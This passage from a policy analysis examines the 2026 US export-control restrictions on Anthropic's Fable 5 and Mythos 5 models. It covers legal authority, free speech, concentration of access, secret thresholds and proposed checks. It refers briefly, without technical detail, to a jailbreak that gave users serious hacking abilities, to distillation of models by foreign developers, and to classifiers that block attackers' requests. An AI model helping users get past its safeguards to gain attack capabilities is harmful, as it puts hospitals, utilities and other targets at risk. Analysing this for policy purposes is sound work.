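The framework could also be expensive for the large companies it covers. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the developer has to wait when it has already paid for training and could start earning the money back. Nolan also cites an Axios report that the company's employees would have limited access to a model under review. That would reduce the company's unfair advantage from using a model before the public can, but it would also slow the company's research and could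 interrupt its safety work.

### The concentration argument

All these restrictions leave a small group with abilities that the public lacks. The developer's staff use a new model first, and can use it to build the next one. Officials come next, and may use the model as well as test it. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Chosen partners then use the model to repair their software and improve their products. The public gets it last, often with safeguards that limit what it can do.

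One early advantage can help win another. For example, Anthropic accepts public credit for finding a software flaw as evidence that an applicant does serious security work. An organisation with Mythos can find more flaws and collect more credits, which will help it when the next model comes out. RUSI sees a similar pattern among developers, for whom early cooperation with the government can help win public contracts. Without shared standards, each developer also has to negotiate alone, so officials can more easily shape what it offers and to whom.

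RUSI's deeper concern is political. When a government treats access as a national security matter, fewer people take part in the decision and fewer can see the reasons for it. Everyone else then has little say over a technology that may change their work and safety, even if the people deciding don't abuse their power.

Critics often add that the gap between insiders and the public grows with every delay, which is true by some measures but not others. If every model reaches the public 30 days late, the public is always 30 days behind. But the gap widens if it is measured by the length of task that models can do. On METR's trend, when insiders have a model that can do 27-hour tasks, the public has one that can do 22-hour tasks. If the trend held for another year, the figures would be about 281 and 232 hours, so the difference would grow from 5 hours to 49. The ratio stays the same, but the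 number of things only insiders can do may become much larger.

The gap in time grows if insiders use their lead to move faster than everyone else, which is plausible for developers that automate their own research. It also grows if the delays get longer, and the clearest case of this is an access tier without an end date.

Two facts limit the argument about concentration. Open-weight models have recently matched restricted hacking skills within months, so no group has kept any one of these skills to itself for long. Most of the gap between a large bank and a corner shop comes from money and staff, so it would remain even if every model were public from its first day. Concentration is a more serious problem when open models are slow to match an ability, or when a few months' lead is enough to gain lasting power.

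### Short terms, published criteria and small operators

One remedy is to end each restriction on a fixed date unless someone gives a reason to extend it. A tier could also end when an open-weight model matches the restricted one. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to reconsider the limits on Mythos 5 on 4 November, when Moonshot published a model that had matched it in hacking tests. Anthropic could reply that a novice can use a hosted service much more easily than a huge file that needs expensive hardware. But it would have to show that this difference still justified excluding honest users.

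Published criteria would help applicants, developers and investors. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what criteria, and what an excluded person can do about it. It contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's power to evaluate general-purpose models, which has a published legal basis. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". However, a fraudster who knows the criteria can prepare a better false application. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing what evidence they require but keeping their fraud detection methods secret.

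Small operators are the hardest group to include. Executive Order 14409 mentions rural hospitals and local utilities, which run important systems with few technical staff. If a hospital with two IT workers got access to Mythos, the model might find hundreds of flaws, mostly in software that the hospital had bought and could not change. Such organisations would benefit less from a place on the list than from money for repairs and help from the suppliers and security firms already on it.

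### The harm avoided

The restrictions could be justified if they prevented enough damage, but none of the estimates above includes that benefit. FutureSearch and Anthropic's prospectus cover only the company's position, and the usage figures show only where customers went. Judging whether the June order was a mistake would also require an estimate of any harm it prevented.

The benefit needed to justify the order may not be very large. If Anthropic lost $300 million in sales, the order would have offset that loss by cutting the chance of a $10 billion attack by three percentage points. A full account would also include what users, defenders and allies lost, which nobody has measured. Some of Anthropic's lost sales went to its competitors, so those sales were not a loss to society as a whole.

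Anthropic could use its own records to help estimate how many attempted attacks the order hindered. Suppose its new classifier blocks 1,000 requests a day and reviewers judge that 10 of them come from real attackers, which would be 180 attempts over 18 days. The reviewers would then have to estimate how many of those attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. If 90% could, the order would have hindered 18 attempts, and most of those might have failed anyway.

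A delay before release produces no usage records, because no outsider has used the model yet. Researchers would instead have to study a similar model released without a delay and count how often people used it to cause harm in its first month.

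## Who decides, and under what law

A government that can restrict a model can misuse that power to help a friendly company or punish a critic. How easily it could do so depends on the law it uses and how many separate choices that law leaves to officials. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a law that Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical secrets crossing a border.

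### The export law behind the June order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence before anyone sends certain items abroad. The department's export-control office, BIS, usually publishes rules and lists of items, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip sales to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule.

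A letter takes effect without a public comment period. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that a letter also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. No such review took place in June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence even to serve Canadian customers. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills give the concern about military intelligence users some factual basis,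 but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

The order applied the deemed-export rule to foreigners inside the United States. Under that rule, an American company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in Texas has exported them to India. The rule makes sense for technical secrets, which the engineer could take home, but it is much less clear that someone who only types questions into a model has received any controlled technology.

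Within a week, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in a letter whether the department had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Who decides, and under what law, depends on what the government thinks is leaving the country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model.

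The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But customers of a hosted service never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and not the service offered to the public.

Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and working attack code could meet that definition. But the order covered every answer, including those that could not meet it, such as a soup recipe. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

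The department's own past positions complicate any attempt to restrict use of the model. BIS has long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and it said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology does not "release" it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power.

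The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. The comparison isn't perfect, since Anthropic itself says Chinese developers have distilled its models on a large scale. But distillation takes many exchanges, so it would better justify limiting bulk use by suspicious accounts than banning a French engineer from using a model to fix a bug.

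Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney at Centre Law Group calls the government's case persuasive if officials had concluded that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities. On that reading, the law is very broad, and it is more cautious to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

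The critics seem to have the better argument about the law's wording, but no court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded the 2018 act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get faster results that way. Negotiating is sensible for each company, but if they all do it, the department can keep using a legal theory that no judge has examined.

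The act also makes export-control decisions harder to challenge in court. It exempts them from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff can't make the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary. The plaintiff has to argue something more difficult, such as that officials went beyond the act or violated the Constitution.

### Free speech

EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that controls on AI models threaten free expression. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software on behalf of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that his source code was protected speech. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines or adequate court review. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear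 the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place.

The June order has the same defects, since it applied "until further notice" and had no published test for ending it. But Bernstein wanted to publish code, while Anthropic was selling answers from a model whose code and weights it keeps secret. The precedent would be more useful to a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights.

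The free-speech argument for a hosted service is different. In a brief in Anthropic's separate case against the Pentagon, the Cato Institute argues that a model's answers reflect its developer's editorial choices, much as a newspaper reflects its editors'. A court could accept this and still allow limits on attack code. In a second encryption case, in 2000, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that judges should also consider what the code can do.

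The free-speech objection is most serious if officials use a restriction to change what a model tells people. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked what law permits the government to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls. A temporary limit on access to hacking tools is much easier to defend than an order to rewrite a model's political answers.

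### The charge of licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now has the equivalent of a licensing system, although Congress never passed one. In its view, the system developed in several steps. Officials first set up a voluntary testing scheme, then used export controls against Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to officials' request to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

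Critics on the free-market right agree. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June directive as the mandatory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed. R Street's Adam Thierer told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The White House denies this. On the day Trump signed the order, David Sacks wrote that it "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. Officials have since maintained that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

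The denial is accurate about the testing scheme, but the government kept its other powers, so whether its requests are voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses one. By the administration's own account, Anthropic declined to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and received a compulsory order the same day. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, an official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before it turned to export law. If that is true, officials had wanted cooperation, and other developers have good reason to treat the next request as an instruction.

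The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It mainly objects that one president can exercise this power without published rules or any effective check.

### Secret thresholds and partner lists

The American law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the threshold for covered models is classified, so the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The firm also warns that the choice of trusted partners could give some companies a competitive advantage.

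Secrecy makes favouritism easier because an excluded group cannot tell why it lost. The Center for American Progress gives the example of only the Republican National Committee getting early access before an election. The Republicans could use the model to secure their computers, analyse voter data and prepare advertisements faster. If the list of those with access were public, the Democrats could complain and officials would have to explain the unequal treatment, but with a secret list the Democrats might not know that the Republicans had access.

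The same article also gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family has invested. Neither example has happened, as far as anyone outside the government knows, but this administration's record with Anthropic makes the general worry reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported in August that federal judge Rita Lin had found that the Pentagon illegally punished the company for its criticism. The government was expected to fight the ruling, so the wider dispute was not settled, and the ruling did not determine why Lutnick sent his letter.

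Honest officials would also benefit from publishing the rules, since they can't easily prove that they followed unpublished criteria. Semafor reported that companies not briefed on the August framework may stay out because they know too little about it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep it private "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

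In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure.

### When speed and secrecy help

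Suppose a criminal gang finds a jailbreak and starts using a public model to hack hospitals. If the government had to publish a proposed restriction and take comments for 30 days, the gang could use the model for another month, and a detailed notice might teach other gangs the technique. An immediate, confidential order avoids both problems, which is a good reason for the government to have some emergency power.

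This argument justifies keeping the technique secret much better than it justifies keeping the rules secret. Attackers learn nothing useful from a published rule that the government may suspend a model for 14 days if a jailbreak gives users a serious new hacking ability. Officials can keep the technique in a classified annex, as the senators proposed for any secret parts of the government's reply to their letter. A judge can read such evidence in private, as American judges already do for intelligence surveillance warrants.

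The developer is a special case because it needs to know the technique to fix the problem. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the June order. If officials feared a leak, they could have shown the written evidence to a few Anthropic engineers who were bound to keep it confidential.

The need for speed also becomes a weaker justification for acting without written reasons as time passes. Once Anthropic had taken both models offline on the evening of 12 June, no outsider could use the jailbreak on them. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted another 18 days, during which officials could have written down their reasons without giving an attacker any extra time.

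### How many decisions each restriction needs

Officials have more chances to play favourites when a rule requires them to make more decisions about named people and companies. The table compares the main types of rule.

| Restriction | What officials have to decide | Closest case in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access tier with partners chosen by government | Whether to admit each applicant, and whether to remove it later | The list attached to Lutnick's letter of 26 June |
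| Country or nationality limit | Whom to bar, and which exceptions to make | The order of 12 June |
| Fixed review window | Whether the rule covers the model | None |
| Approval | Whether and when the developer may release the model | The licence requirement for Fable 5 |

The preview of GPT-5.6 involved about 20 partners. Sam Altman reportedly told his staff that officials approved them one by one. If so, each decision gave officials a chance to show favouritism, and they would have more chances in a preview with more partners.

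The return of Mythos 5 also shows how a tier can give officials continuing influence. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios found no explanation of what that meant. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed. A company that depends on such permission may hesitate to criticise the officials who can withdraw it.

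One advantage of making many decisions is that outsiders can look for a pattern in them. Suppose 100 equally qualified firms apply, half of them donors to the president's party, and officials admit 45 of the 50 donors but only 30 of the other 50. That gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so an auditor could ask officials to explain it. But the auditor would need to see the applications as well as the approvals, and the government has published neither.

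An approval rule requires one decision per model, and that decision is hard to hide. Everyone knew that Fable 5 was gone. But the decision can take away a company's main product, and outsiders have few similar cases to compare it with. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that a government should treat like cases alike, so if advanced hacking skills justified the June order, other developers should have received letters too. Officials could answer that the other models were less capable, but outsiders could judge that claim only if officials published some evidence.

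A fixed window gives officials the least discretion. If the law covered every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, and allowed each one to be released after 30 days, officials would have almost nothing to decide. They have more discretion under the voluntary window in Executive Order 14409, because a secret test determines which models it covers and the government helps choose which partners get access next.

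But a fixed review window would not have dealt with the events of June. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its launch, and they received Amazon's finding afterwards, when any window would have closed. They would still have needed the power to recall the model. A government can remove most discretion from routine releases, but it will need some for emergencies, where the proposed checks matter most.

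### Five proposed checks

| Check | Who has proposed or asked for it | What it would have meant for the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The coalition of 28 organisations; the five senators | A public standard for when a jailbreak justifies a recall |
| Written reasons | The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act; the senators asked about notice and a chance to rebut the evidence | A description of the danger and of what Anthropic had to fix |
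| Time limits | Anthropic; the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | An end date instead of "until further notice" |
| Judicial review | Anthropic; the Center for American Progress | A quick hearing on the evidence |
| Congressional override | The Center for American Progress | A way for Congress to end the restriction |

BIS could publish criteria without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and list them in a temporary category of controlled items. Developers could then check their models against the list. Attackers would learn roughly which abilities worry the government, but they can already learn that from developers' safety reports.

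Judicial review is only useful if it is fast. Legion sued on the eleventh day of the June order, and the order ended seven days later. An ordinary lawsuit would have taken months. A time limit helps because the restriction ends even if no judge has heard the case. Officials could get around the limit by issuing a new order each time the old one expires, but the law could require stronger evidence for each renewal.

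Congressional override is probably the weakest check. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting to. It has to pass a bill, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after, say, 90 days unless Congress votes to extend it. The president would then need Congress's support to continue a restriction.

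### The power Anthropic would accept

Anthropic supports giving the government some power over releases. Two days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Under this proposal, the government could block a model if these tests found unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes the other three worse. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When the order came, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

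Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out some options. Under one, an agency would have to ask a court to fine a developer or restrict a model. If a catastrophe was imminent, a restriction could start at once but would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. Under another, the agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk, but only on specific grounds, such as a missing safety report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

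This second option would protect a developer from a hostile official, but it could stop a well-informed official from acting in time. Amazon was not Fable 5's appointed evaluator, so its report alone would not have been enough. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a limit, since the developer would normally hire the evaluator. However, the framework suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

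A law could deal with this gap by letting a credible outside report trigger a new independent evaluation within a few days. The agency could suspend the affected functions during the evaluation, but would have to restore them if the evaluator found no serious danger. In June, the evaluator could have repeated Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and the other public models. Anthropic did roughly this itself over the following two weeks.
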